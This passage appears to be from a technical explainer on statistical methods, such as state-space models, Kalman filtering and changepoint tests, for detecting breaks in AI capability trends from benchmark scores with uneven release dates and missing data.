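A positive result does not identify the cause. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers, based mainly on interviews with the people involved, and acknowledged that it could not publish the details. Staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI, but the company estimated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold.

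### Errors in the index itself

All these analyses estimate the index first and then fit lines to it as though each value were exact. The line fit behind Epoch AI's April 2024 result gives the index values equal weight, even though their precision varies greatly. The interval is 7 points wide for Gemini 3 Pro, about 18 each for GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, and 33 for Megatron-Turing NLG, an early record-setter.

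Giving uncertain points less weight would help, but the estimates for different models also share errors. The estimated capability of every model tested on a new benchmark depends on the estimated difficulty of that benchmark. If the difficulty estimate is 0.2 units too high, models measured mainly on that benchmark will all look up to 0.2 units too capable. At Ho and colleagues' average rate, 0.2 units is more than four months of progress. Because these capability estimates shift together, they can lie close to a straight line even when they are all too high.

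Suppose nine models follow a break. Each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and all share another error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of their average level is

√(2²/9 + 1.5²) ≈ 1.6

An analyst who estimates the noise from the scatter around the line captures only its independent part, and so calculates a standard error of 2/√9, or about 0.7. This makes the evidence for a level break look almost two and a half times as strong as it is.

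Repeating the whole analysis on different sets of benchmarks captures some of this shared error. Anthropic re-estimated its index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took its error bars from the spread. It also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to check that the slope ratio was fairly stable.

The 80% samples overlap so much that they probably understate the uncertainty. For a simple average of N independent benchmark results with variance v, the variance between such samples is

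(v / 0.8N) · (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 · v/N

The full average has a variance of v/N, so the spread between samples is only half the average's true standard error. The index is more complicated than an average, but if it behaves similarly and Anthropic did not rescale the spread, the index's error bars should be about twice as wide.

The other problem with a two-step analysis is that new scores change the estimated capabilities of older models. Until the month 18 model arrives, the three-benchmark example has nine scores and nine unknowns, so the index fits perfectly whatever the scores are. That model's scores are the first check on the links between benchmarks, and if they disagree with those links, the older estimates change.

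Real revisions are usually small but can reorder models with close scores. GPT-5.1 is 0.25 points above GPT-5 in the table Epoch AI used for its April 2024 result, but 0.37 points below it in Epoch's August 2026 table. Anthropic also recalculates its whole index whenever it adds models, and says the changes are well within the error bars.

Revisions to the index matter most when someone repeats the test after every release. The newest model's position is always the least certain and may change as evaluators add scores. Running the test on today's index to see whether it would have caught a past break uses information that nobody had then. To avoid this, Anthropic re-estimated its index for each past release date using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out.

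With enough releases, this procedure could also estimate the false-alarm rate, provided the earlier trend was steady. Anthropic's record is too short for that. Even if independent checks on eight earlier models had produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

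## How does a state-space model handle uneven dates and missing scores?

A state-space model combines the two steps of a stitched-index analysis, estimating capability and fitting a trend. It describes an unobserved trend that changes over time and treats each score as a noisy reading of that trend on the day of release. The release dates can be unevenly spaced, and a missing score just means there is one fewer reading.

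### A trend that moves between releases

The hidden trend has a level L, which is capability at a given time, and a slope B, which is the pace of progress. Between releases the level grows at the current slope, and the slope itself drifts by small random amounts. Over a gap of d months,

L(t + d) = L(t) + d·B(t) + u

B(t + d) = B(t) + w

Here u and w are random terms with mean zero and covariance matrix

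q · [d³/3, d²/2; d²/2, d]

The first entry is the variance of u, the last is the variance of w, and the other two are their covariance. The number q sets how fast the slope drifts. The entries follow from the timing of the drift. A change in slope that comes x months into the gap has d − x months left to move the level, so

Var(u) = q · ∫₀^d (d − x)² dx = q·d³/3

The same reasoning gives a covariance of q · ∫₀^d (d − x) dx = q·d²/2. The slope keeps every change in full, so its variance grows by q·d.

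Uncertainty about the level therefore grows quickly with the length of the gap. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, 104 days separate o1 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16 days separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from o3. The slope's drift adds about 275 times as much variance to the level over the 104-day gap as over the 16-day gap.

The model needs no interpolation because its equations work for any gap length d. A six-month gap adds 72q to the variance of the level, whether the model covers it in one step, in a two-month step followed by a four-month step, or in 180 daily steps. Days without scores therefore don't change the estimates, whereas daily interpolation fills them with values that look like data.

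If q is zero, the trend is a straight line. If q is 0.01, with capability in points and time in months, the slope's change over a year has a standard deviation of 0.35 points a month.

### Predict, select, update

The Kalman filter estimates the hidden trend one release at a time. It carries forward a best estimate m of the level and slope, and a covariance matrix P that describes the estimate's uncertainty. *Diagnostic checking and Intra-daily effects in Time series models* (Koopman, 1992) traces the filter to Kalman's work in 1960 and describes its spread from engineering into statistics and economics.

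At each release, the filter first predicts. With F = [1, d; 0, 1] and Q for the covariance matrix above,

m⁻ = F·m

P⁻ = F·P·Fᵀ + Q

Next, the filter selects the expected-score equations for the benchmarks on which this model has a score. *Missing Values*, a section of the textbook *Analysis of Financial Time Series*, does this with a matrix J made from rows of the identity matrix. In the three-benchmark example, the month 9 model has scores on A and C, so J consists of the first and third rows. If a date has no scores, the filter keeps its prediction and goes to the next date.

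Finally it updates. Let H be the matrix that converts level and slope into expected scores, and R the covariance matrix of the noise, both cut down to the observed benchmarks. If v is the vector of differences between actual and predicted scores, then

S = H·P⁻·Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻·Hᵀ·S⁻¹

m = m⁻ + K·v

P = P⁻ − K·S·Kᵀ

S is the variance of the filter's prediction errors, as implied by the model. The gain, K, determines how far an error moves the estimate. The same error moves the estimate further when the prediction was more uncertain or the scores are more precise.

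The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single hidden quantity. Suppose the slope is known, the level has variance 1.0 after the last release, and the variance grows by 0.1 a month. Six months later it is 1.6. A new model then gets one score with noise variance 1. Precisions, which are the reciprocals of variances, add up, so the new variance is

1 / (1/1.6 + 1/1) ≈ 0.62

With two scores, the variance after the update is 1 / (1/1.6 + 2), or 0.38. With one score, the gain is 1.6/2.6, or 0.62, so if the filter had predicted 100 and the score was 103, the estimate would move to 101.8.

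### Why more benchmarks cannot replace more models

That calculation wrongly treats two scores from one model as independent readings of the trend. Both scores contain that model's release effect, so no number of benchmarks can show whether the trend has risen or the model lies above it.

In a state-space model, the release effect is one extra random term per model, shared by all its scores. If it has variance r and each score has separate noise of variance s², the average of n scores reads the trend with noise variance

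r + s²/n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With r = 0.5 and s² = 1, the starting variance of 1.6 falls as follows:

| Scores for the new model | Variance without a release effect | Variance with a release effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.38 |

Models in Ho and colleagues' matrix have about seven scores on average. Running every other existing benchmark on a model with seven scores would lower the variance from 0.46 to 0.38 at best. Adding a second model released at the same time, also with seven scores, would lower it to 0.27. Three models with one score each also give 0.38, so they provide as much information about the trend as one model with unlimited scores.

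The comparison assumes that the three models have independent release effects, which is doubtful if they come from one company. *AI Cartography* (2026) includes a random effect for each model's contributor, alongside the model's size and how it is deployed. A company effect creates another floor, which only models from other companies can lower.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) provides some evidence that release effects are large. It looked for a few underlying factors behind benchmark scores, and the leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. The paper then adjusted every benchmark for release date, to remove the correlation due to a shared upward trend, and refitted the factors. The leading factor's share fell only to 59.6%. Most of the shared variation therefore seems to come from differences between models of similar date, although the 95% interval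 for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points.

Repeated runs of one task have a floor of their own. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and let repeated attempts by one system at one task be correlated. If the success probability is p and the correlation between attempts is ρ, the success rate over n attempts has variance

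p(1 − p) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More attempts reduce the second term but leave the first.

An analyst can separate the release effect from ordinary score noise only if some models have several scores. Separating it from short-lived movements of the trend also requires models released close together, because the trend cannot explain a large gap between two models released in the same week.

### The three-benchmark example with a slope

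When the slope is also unknown, the filter estimates it from the same releases. The table below shows the filter's results for the earlier example, with q = 0.01, s² = 1 and r = 0.5. For simplicity, the example assumes that the starting levels of the three benchmarks are known and that a one-point rise in capability adds one point to each. Before month 0, the level has a variance of 100, meaning it is almost unknown, and the slope has a standard error of 1 point a month.

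| Release | Benchmarks observed | Level variance before update | Level variance after update | Standard error of slope after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | A, B | 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Month 2 | A | 5.02 | 1.15 | 0.63 |
| Month 3 | A, B | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Month 9 | A, C | 11.23 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Month 10 | B, C | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Month 18 | B, C | 6.40 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

The variance jumps to 11.23 before month 9 mainly because the slope is still uncertain and the six-month gap multiplies that uncertainty. Drift over the gap contributes only 0.72.

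The releases at months 9 and 10 have two scores each but affect the estimates very differently. The month 9 release halves the standard error of the slope because it comes long enough after the previous release to show how fast capability has grown. The month 10 release comes only a month later and barely reduces that error, though it makes the estimate of the level more precise. By month 18, the slope is slightly less certain than at month 10 because it has had eight months to drift. When q is above zero, older releases gradually become less informative about the current pace.

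Suppose that after month 3 the estimated level is 53 and the estimated slope is 1 point a month, so the prediction for month 9 is 59. If the two new scores average 62 on the same scale, the level rises to 61.8 and the slope to 1.38 points a month. One model has then raised the estimated pace by more than a third. The same three-point gap between scores and prediction at month 10 would raise the slope by only 0.25.

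### Estimating the variances and loadings

In practice the analyst does not know q, r or s² and has to estimate them from the same scores. The filter makes this possible because its prediction errors give the likelihood. For any choice of parameters, the log-likelihood is

−½ · Σ [n·ln(2π) + ln|S| + vᵀ·S⁻¹·v]

The sum runs over releases, n is the number of scores for each model, and |S| is the determinant of S. The last term penalises prediction errors that are large relative to the variance the filter predicted, and the middle term penalises a filter that always predicts a large variance.

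In the one-state example, a single score has a prediction-error variance of 2.6 without a release effect and 3.1 with one. If the score misses its prediction by 3 points, the two penalties add up to 4.4 without the release effect and 4.0 with it, so the model with the release effect fits better. If the miss is only half a point, the totals are 1.05 without the effect and 1.21 with it, so the model without it fits better. The maximum-likelihood estimate minimises the total penalty across all observed scores.

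The filter also accounts for errors shared across benchmarks, so one exceptional model adds less to the squared-error penalty than two unrelated errors of the same size would. For example, if a model beats its prediction by 3 points on each of two benchmarks, the penalty is 3.5. It would be 5.8 if the filter treated the two errors as unrelated.

Missing scores drop out of the likelihood. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Dynamic Factor Models with Incomplete Data* (2022) shows why for models in which the series are related only through the hidden factors. In these models, the integral over the missing values equals one. Leaving them out gives valid estimates only if the gaps are ignorable.

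Jones (1980), in *Maximum Likelihood Fitting of ARMA Models to Time Series with Missing Observations*, applied the approach to series that fluctuate around a stable average. Harvey and Pierse (1984), in *Estimating Missing Observations in Economic Time Series*, extended it to series without a stable average, including any with a wandering trend. Maravall and Peña (1996) note in *Missing Observations and Additive Outliers in Time Series Models* that this extension did not allow gaps at the beginning or end of a series. That restriction would exclude most benchmarks, because turnover leaves gaps at one end or the other. Kohn and Ansley (1986) removed the restriction by transforming the data so that the likelihood no longer depended on the unknown starting values.

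Maravall and Peña also separate parameter estimation from computing the missing values. The analyst first estimates the parameters by maximising the likelihood, then computes the missing values. A changepoint test can use the likelihood alone, so it doesn't require the second step.

If the software needs a complete table, an analyst can fill each empty cell with any number and add a separate unknown error for that cell, which absorbs the number. *Missing observations in ARIMA models* (1999) shows that this is equivalent to skipping the gaps if the analyst corrects the likelihood. Without the correction, the arbitrary numbers affect the parameter estimates.

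Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a common way to estimate the parameters when a model has many of them. *An Approach to Time Series Smoothing and Forecasting Using the EM Algorithm* (Shumway and Stoffer, 1982) combines it with the Kalman filter for series with gaps. EM uses an initial guess at the parameters to estimate the hidden trend and its uncertainty. It then re-estimates the parameters from that trend, allowing for the uncertainty, and repeats both steps until the values settle. No round can lower the likelihood, but the method can stop at a local maximum, so trying several starting guesses is worthwhile.

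*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Factor Models* (Banbura and Modugno, 2014) adapted EM to many series with any pattern of gaps. Economic indicators come out with different delays and frequencies, and some began decades after others. Benchmarks differ in much the same ways. The method also allows a series' deviations from the common trend to persist over time. In AI data, a persistent deviation could represent a year when developers concentrated on coding and every new model scored above trend on coding benchmarks.

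### Looking back with later data

The filter's estimate for any date uses only scores up to that date. Smoothing runs back through the releases and revises each estimate using later scores.

In the one-state example, the level had variance 1.0 at month 0, and a model with one score arrived six months later. That score also measures the month 0 level, with noise variance 1.6 if we again leave out the release effect (0.6 from six months of movement and 1 from the score itself). Combining the score with the earlier estimate lowers the variance at month 0 from 1.0 to 0.62. At month 3, which has no score, smoothing halves the variance from 1.3 to 0.65.

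The smoothed trend is therefore least certain in the middle of the gap. Linear interpolation gives the opposite pattern.

Smoothed values can still mislead a search for a break. If the month 6 score is 3 points above its prediction, smoothing raises the estimated level by 1.2 points at month 0, 1.5 at month 3 and 1.8 at month 6. A sudden jump at month 6 would look like a gradual rise that began at month 0. Running an ordinary changepoint test on the smoothed trend would repeat the mistake of treating filled-in values as data. Smoothing also doesn't change the estimate for the newest release, because there is no later data.

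The filter's prediction errors are safer to examine. If the state-space model is right, they are uncorrelated from one release to the next, so a run of positive errors suggests that the model has missed something. Koopman also used smoothed estimates of the random terms to tell isolated outliers from lasting changes. In AI data, a large release effect would point to one unusual AI model, while a large disturbance in the level would point to a shift that later AI models shared.

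### Different benchmarks on one trend

Real benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how strongly they respond to capability. With several of them, the equation for model m on benchmark b becomes

score(b, m) = a_b + λ_b · (L(t_m) + r_m) + e_bm

Here t_m is the release date, r_m is the release effect, a_b is the benchmark's baseline and e_bm is the noise in one score. The loading λ_b is the number of points the benchmark score rises when capability rises by one unit. The analyst has to fix one baseline and one loading to set the scale, as with a stitched index.

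The information in a score is proportional to its squared loading, λ_b², divided by its noise variance. In the one-state example without a release effect, a score with a loading of 1 lowers the variance from 1.6 to 0.62, but one with a loading of 0.5 lowers it only to 1.14.

When evaluators replace one benchmark with another and no AI model is tested on both, a stitched index cannot link them, but a state-space model can do so using release dates. It sets the new benchmark's baseline so that the trend continues smoothly through the changeover. This hides any real jump at that moment, because a 5-point jump and a baseline 5 points higher produce the same scores. Only scores from AI models tested on both benchmarks can distinguish the two.

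Scores between 0 and 100% also need a transformation, usually the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near both ends. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses it for a single-capability estimate covering several hundred models. The logit also multiplies the noise by about 1/(p(1 − p)), so the same amount of noise in the raw score produces about 28 times as much variance at 95% as at 50%. If a score of 50% lowers the variance of the level from 1.6 to 0.62, a score of 95% lowers it only to 1.51. The filter can account for this automatically if R contains a different variance for each score.

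*The Price of Intelligence* found that capability estimates were most precise for the best models, contrary to its expectation that saturation would make them least precise. The median standard error was 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 in the most capable fifth. It was also lower for models released in 2026 than for those from 2024. The number of scores per model explained much of the variation in standard error. The newest models can therefore be measured well if the collection of scores is large enough, but these standard errors cover only the uncertainty in each model's capability, not the release effect that separates the model from the trend.

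The logit is infinite for scores of exactly 0 or 100%. The analyst can instead model the number of tasks solved, or give the scores a distribution that stays between 0 and 1. The Kalman equations are then no longer exact, so the analyst needs an approximation or a simulation method. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) deals with the same problem for wins, draws and losses between players whose strength changes over time. It uses a faster approximate filter because simulation becomes too slow with thousands of players and many periods. The AI score matrix is small enough for full simulation.

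### Applications to AI benchmarks

Most statistical models of AI scores published in 2025 and 2026 estimate a fixed capability for each AI model, with dates considered only afterwards, and include no hidden trend that changes over time. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, estimate their most detailed model with EM but use release dates only to draw the chart. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits one capability factor to 785 model versions from 64 developers and treats capability as "a time-invariant property of the weights". That is reasonable for a single version, whose weights do not change. In a state-space model, the trend from which new versions come changes over time.

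Rating systems from chess and online games contain filters, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies two of these systems, Glicko and TrueSkill, to language models. But its Glicko rating periods are attempts at individual questions instead of calendar months. The ratings become more certain as questions accumulate but contain no information about progress over time.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, comes closer. Moss models ability as a smooth function of release date plus a random effect for each AI model, which acts as a release effect around a fixed curve. Moss estimates task difficulty, ability and the curve together, so uncertainty about the scores carries through to the trend. Moss tried four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well and predicted successes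 and failures with almost identical accuracy.

The straight line gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years, while the quadratic gave July 2028 to March 2032. Moss did not fit a line with a breakpoint. A joint model handles the uncertainty properly, but its conclusions are still limited by the evidence in the releases.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, presents the model closest to a full state-space model. It replaces the single capability number with four skills, and each benchmark has a loading on each skill. Observed scores follow a Beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and each benchmark has a floor for random guessing. Only 6% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score.

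With so few scores, repeated fits without further assumptions produced two different sets of skills, so the Lab added two assumptions. The first is a ranking of human groups, with experts at least as good as generalists on every skill. The second is that each model in a family, such as the Claude Opus line, should improve on the previous one by an amount that grows with the time between them. This is similar to the term d·B(t) in the transition equation. With both assumptions, all the runs produced the same four skills, and predictions of held-out scores improved. However, four of the ten runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the rest.

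When a new model has few scores, its estimated ability comes largely from the family assumption's expectation of improvement, so a break test on such estimates would partly be testing that assumption. The Lab found an extreme case in a skill defined by older question-answering benchmarks. Nobody had tested any frontier model on those benchmarks, and the Lab left the skill out of its forecasts.

### Assumptions that AI data strain

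The filter skips a score that a developer withheld just as it skips one that nobody measured, so it does not correct for selective reporting. It also does not correct for developers who time releases based on their results.

Gaussian noise is another doubtful assumption. The standard filter moves its estimate in proportion to the prediction error, however large. In the month 9 example, scores averaging 20 points above the prediction would raise the level by 18 points and the slope by 2.6 points a month, even if the cause was a mistake in the testing software. Noise distributions with heavier tails allow for occasional extreme values, so a single one moves the estimate less. They could also give less weight to the first model after a genuine jump until later models score similarly.

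The model also requires each benchmark's baseline and loading to stay constant. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that revised benchmarks do not always keep the same scale and that testing procedures change. An analyst can treat each version as a separate benchmark with its own baseline and loading, but this splits series that are already short.

A loading can also vary between parts of the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Elsewhere, it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the human working time. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If ability rose steadily, the logarithm of the time horizon would start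 rising faster at about 2 minutes and slow down again at about 30. In a state-space model with a constant loading, this would appear as two changes in the pace of progress.

*A Quasi Maximum Likelihood Approach for Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models* (Doz, Giannone and Reichlin) showed that ignoring correlations between the errors has a negligible effect on the estimated trend when there are many dates and many series. The guarantees in *Quasi maximum likelihood estimation of high-dimensional approximate dynamic matrix factor models* (Barigozzi and Trapin, 2025) also apply as the number of dates and the size of the table both grow without limit. But AI benchmarks usually last one to three years, and *The Price of Intelligence* found the remaining correlations between benchmarks too sparse to analyse for further factors.

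With few dates, the variances are uncertain. Suppose we could measure release effects exactly for 17 models, the number in Epoch AI's April 2024 frontier series, and estimated the variance of those effects at 0.5. The 95% interval for the variance would still run from 0.28 to 1.16. The floor of 0.38 in the one-state example could then be between 0.24 and 0.67.

The drift q is harder still to estimate because nobody observes the slope directly. In short records, maximum likelihood often estimates q as exactly zero even when the slope does drift. The trend is then a straight line, so ordinary drift in the pace of progress looks like a break. If q is too large, the trend follows a real break and leaves little for a test to detect. An increase of 1 point a month in the slope within a year is 2.9 standard deviations of ordinary drift when q is 0.01, but only 0.9 when q is 0.1.

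## How can a joint break be tested on the observed scores alone?

A state-space model can test for a break without filling in missing scores, because the break is one more term in the equation for each observed score. A simpler method, MissCUSUM, compares the average observed score before and after a date. It doesn't require a model of how the trend moves. However, it tests for jumps, while most of the debate about AI progress is about slopes.

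### Adding a break to the state-space model

For a candidate date τ, the analyst adds this term to the expected score on benchmark b:

g_b · max(0, t − τ)

The term is zero for models released before τ and grows by g_b points a month afterwards. The analyst fits the model with and without these terms and computes the likelihood-ratio statistic

LR(τ) = 2 · (log-likelihood with the break − log-likelihood without it)

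If the noise variances are known, the statistic equals ĝᵀ·V⁻¹·ĝ, where ĝ is the list of estimated slope changes and V is their covariance matrix. When the estimates are independent, this is the sum of the squares of each estimate divided by its standard error, (estimate / standard error)².

In the three-benchmark example, suppose the candidate date is month 6, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and there are no release effects. Each benchmark has its own starting level and slope.

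| Benchmark | Months with scores | Values of max(0, t − 6) | Standard error of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 3, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 2.4 |
| B | 0, 3, 10, 18 | 0, 0, 4, 12 | 0.85 |
| C | 9, 10, 18 | 3, 4, 12 | No estimate |

Benchmark C has no scores before the break, so its break term is a straight line that its own slope already fits. If A and B have the same slope change, combining them gives a standard error of 0.80 for that change. An increase from one point a month to two is then 1.25 standard errors, and a one-sided 5% test with a known break date would detect it about 35% of the time.

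C can contribute to the test if all three benchmarks follow one shared trend and respond equally to it. Its slope after month 6 can then be compared with the earlier slopes of A and B, which lowers the standard error to 0.50 and raises the power to 63%. However, if C gains two points for each point gained on the other benchmarks, the test will count that difference as evidence of faster progress.

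The analyst must also decide whether the size of the break can differ between benchmarks. Suppose four independent benchmarks each have an estimated slope change of 1.5 standard errors. A test that allows four separate sizes gives a statistic of 4 · 1.5² = 9.0, just below the 5% threshold of 9.5 for a date chosen in advance. If the test assumes one shared size, the average estimate is three of its own standard errors above zero, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.001.

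Allowing each benchmark its own break size works better when the changes are uneven. If one benchmark changes by three standard errors and the other three do not change, the test with separate sizes has 66% power, against 44% for the test with a shared size, which uses the average change. If two benchmarks speed up and two slow down by the same amount, the changes cancel in the average and the shared-size test cannot detect them. A shared size is therefore better for testing whether AI progress sped up in general, and separate sizes are better for testing whether anything changed.

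### Searching over dates

If the analyst does not know the break date, the test statistic is the largest value of LR(τ) over all candidate dates. Ordinary critical values are then too low because τ has no true value if progress was steady. In that case all the g_b are zero, so the model predicts the same scores for every τ. AIC and BIC were too lenient on the April 2024 break for the same reason. Davies (1977) analysed this problem in *Hypothesis Testing When a Nuisance Parameter Is Present Only Under the Alternative*.

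When there is no break, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time at any single date, but searching across many dates raises that rate. Five independent tests would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time, and ten would do so 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring candidate dates use overlapping data, so a real search raises the rate by less than the same number of independent tests would.

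*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives thresholds that allow for this overlap. For a search over the middle 70% of a long record, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to almost 9 when one parameter can change, and from 9.5 to about 16 when four can. These thresholds assume long records and no trend in the explanatory variables, so they do not apply directly to slope breaks in short AI series.

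Andrews also showed that if the search includes dates with almost no data on one side, the largest statistic grows without limit as the record gets longer. Excluding the first and last 15% of the record avoids this, but in a four-year record the search then skips the latest seven months, where an analyst worried about a new acceleration would most want to look.

Including those dates adds little information. If only one model comes after τ, the break term can fit its score exactly, so the test measures only how far that model lies from the old trend.

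### How a drifting slope can absorb a break

The state-space model already allows the slope to drift at a rate set by q. The test must therefore distinguish a real break from ordinary drift as well as from noise in the scores. The drift limits the test's power no matter how long the record is.

Suppose models come out at regular intervals, and let R be the noise variance of one reading multiplied by the number of months between readings. At frequency ω, the noise and drift together have strength R + q/ω⁴, and a slope break of size g has strength g²/ω⁴. Adding up the signal-to-noise ratio over all frequencies gives

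(signal-to-noise ratio)² = (g²/2π) · ∫ dω / (R·ω⁴ + q) = g² / (2√2 · R^(1/4) · q^(3/4))

For one model a month, a noise variance of 1 and a slope break of one point a month, the limits are:

| Drift q | Highest possible signal-to-noise ratio | Power at a known date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9 | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 41% |

If the trend on each side were perfectly straight, six months of data before and after the break would give a ratio of 3.0, and a year on each side would give 8.5. With q = 0.01, the ratio never exceeds 3.3, however long the record, because the slope drifts too much for data from distant years to help much in estimating its value just before the break.

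Letting the shared trend drift makes joint breaks harder to detect than breaks in a single benchmark. If all the benchmarks accelerate together, the trend can bend to fit them. If only one accelerates, the trend cannot follow it without fitting the others badly, so the break is easier to detect. A flexible state-space model may therefore be better at finding a break in coding alone than a break in AI progress as a whole.

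The test result also depends on how the analyst estimates q. If a series contains a break, a model without a break term can fit it with a large q, and a test that keeps this q will have little power. The analyst can avoid this by re-estimating q with the break term included, but short records often give an estimate of zero, which can make the test detect breaks too readily. It is safer to report the result for several fixed values of q. If a break is convincing at q = 0.001 but not at 0.01, the finding depends on an assumption about how steady progress normally is.

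### Using shocks to find a break

An analyst can also look for breaks without adding a term for each date. In *Diagnostic Checking of Unobserved-Components Time Series Models*, Harvey and Koopman (1992) used the smoothed estimates of the model's random terms, which help separate outliers from lasting changes. They divided each estimate by its standard deviation to make unusual values stand out.

These estimates are correlated over time even if the model is right. A slope break also changes the level gradually, so its effect tends to spread across several dates instead of producing one clear spike. The method is useful for choosing what to investigate, but counting the large values is not a valid joint test.

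De Jong and Penzer (1998), in *Diagnosing Shocks in Time Series*, showed how to test for an outlier, a level break or another chosen shock at every date with one run of the Kalman filter and smoother, instead of refitting the model thousands of times. The test statistics use the variances from the fit without a break, however, so an inflated q can still hide a break. Refitting the model with a break at the most promising dates is a sensible check.

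The analyst can compare a level break with a release effect in this way for AI data. Both explanations fit the newest AI model's scores equally well, so the comparison is informative only after the next release.

### A Bayesian test for a change in trend

Schütz and Holschneider (2011), in *Detection of trend changes in time series using Bayesian inference*, model a slope break as two straight lines that meet at an unknown date, where the size of the noise can also change. They calculate a probability for every possible date instead of picking the one with the largest statistic. The method uses the actual observation dates, so it needs no regular grid.

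A simulation measured how missing data affected the result. It used a series of 200 points with a break at point 80, from which up to 87.5% of the points were deleted at random, 50 times at each sample size. With 100 points left, nearly all the estimated break dates fell between 76.0 and 83.5. With 25 left, the probabilities still had a clear peak. The width of the peak was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so it was about 2.8 times as wide with 25 points as with 200.

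The simulated break was unusually easy to find, so this result may be less encouraging than it looks for AI, where a frontier series may have fewer than 25 models. The trend fell by 0.24 units per step before the break and by only 0.02 afterwards. The standard deviation of the noise was also about 15 times as large at the start of the series as at the break. The method could therefore locate the date partly from the change in noise, which AI scores may not show.

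Random deletion also leaves points on both sides of the break. With 25 points left, about 10 would come before the break and 15 after it, whereas a recent break in AI progress might have 23 models before it and two after. The deletion experiment used only series that contained a break, so it does not measure the false-alarm rate.

The study's other example, 100 years of flow measurements for the Nile at Aswan, shows how a level break can be separated from a slope break. The flow dropped around 1899. With both kinds of change allowed, the method dated the break to 1898, with an interval from 1895 to 1901. The estimated level fell from 1.12 to 0.82, and the intervals for both slopes included zero, so the data supported a single drop with no lasting trend before or after it.

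To decide whether a break exists at all, Schütz and Holschneider use a Bayes factor, which compares how well the models with and without a break predict the data. The result depends on the range of break sizes that the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Suppose the estimated slope change is 2.5 standard errors, and the prior for its true size is a normal distribution centred on zero. The Bayes factors are then:

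| Standard deviation of prior, in standard errors | Bayes factor for a break |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.23 |

The same estimate favours a break by about three to one under a narrow prior, but no break by about four to one under a very wide prior, because the wide prior gives most of its weight to enormous breaks that the data rule out. Schütz and Holschneider use flat priors for the slopes, which are fine for estimating the date but leave the Bayes factor for a break without a definite scale. An analyst of AI progress would have to choose a plausible range of slope changes, such as from a halving to a quadrupling of the pace.

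### Comparing observed averages with MissCUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a long-established family of methods for finding a change in an average. Follain, Wang and Samworth (2021), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation with heterogeneous missingness*, adapted it to data with gaps. For each series and candidate date, their MissCUSUM statistic is

√(L·R / (L + R)) · (mean of observed scores after − mean of observed scores before)

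Here L is the number of observed scores before the date and R is the number after it. The square-root weight gives the statistic the same noise variance at every date. If either side has no scores, the statistic is zero.

With 42 scores, an even split around the break gives a weight of √(441/42), or 3.24. A split of 40 before and 2 after gives only √(80/42), or 1.38. Collecting more old scores hardly helps in the second case, because with only two scores after the break, even an unlimited number of old ones would raise the weight only to 1.41.

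MissCUSUM assumes that a series is flat on each side of the break, which AI scores are not. If B has no break but starts at 30 and rises by one point a month, its scores are 30 and 33 before month 6, and 40 and 48 afterwards. The difference between the averages is 12.5 points and the weight is 1, so with a noise standard deviation of 2 points, the test would wrongly find a jump of more than six standard errors.

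The analyst therefore has to fit a trend together with the break, which changes the weights. The table below compares three versions for 42 evenly spaced monthly scores. For a slope break, the squared weight is approximately (L·R/(L + R))³/3, so the slope weight is roughly the cube of the MissCUSUM weight, divided by √3.

| Scores before and after | Level break, no trend | Level break, with trend | Slope break, with trend |
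|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 21 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 19.6 |
| 30 and 12 | 2.93 | 1.82 | 14.5 |
| 36 and 6 | 2.27 | 1.80 | 6.7 |
| 40 and 2 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.5 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is the weight times the size of the break, divided by the noise standard deviation. Level breaks are in points and slope breaks in points a month, so the last column is not directly comparable with the others. Within that column, the values drop steeply as the later scores cover fewer months. With a noise standard deviation of 2 points, a slope break of one point a month gives a ratio of 9.8 when the split is even, 3.4 with six months of later scores and about 0.8 with two months.

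For a level break, fitting the trend halves the weight of an even split, because a rising line can fit much of a jump in the middle of a record. It fits a jump near the end less well. With 42 scores in total, a test on trending data is therefore slightly better at finding a jump followed by six scores than one followed by 21. Finding a slope break, however, requires waiting for more scores after the break.

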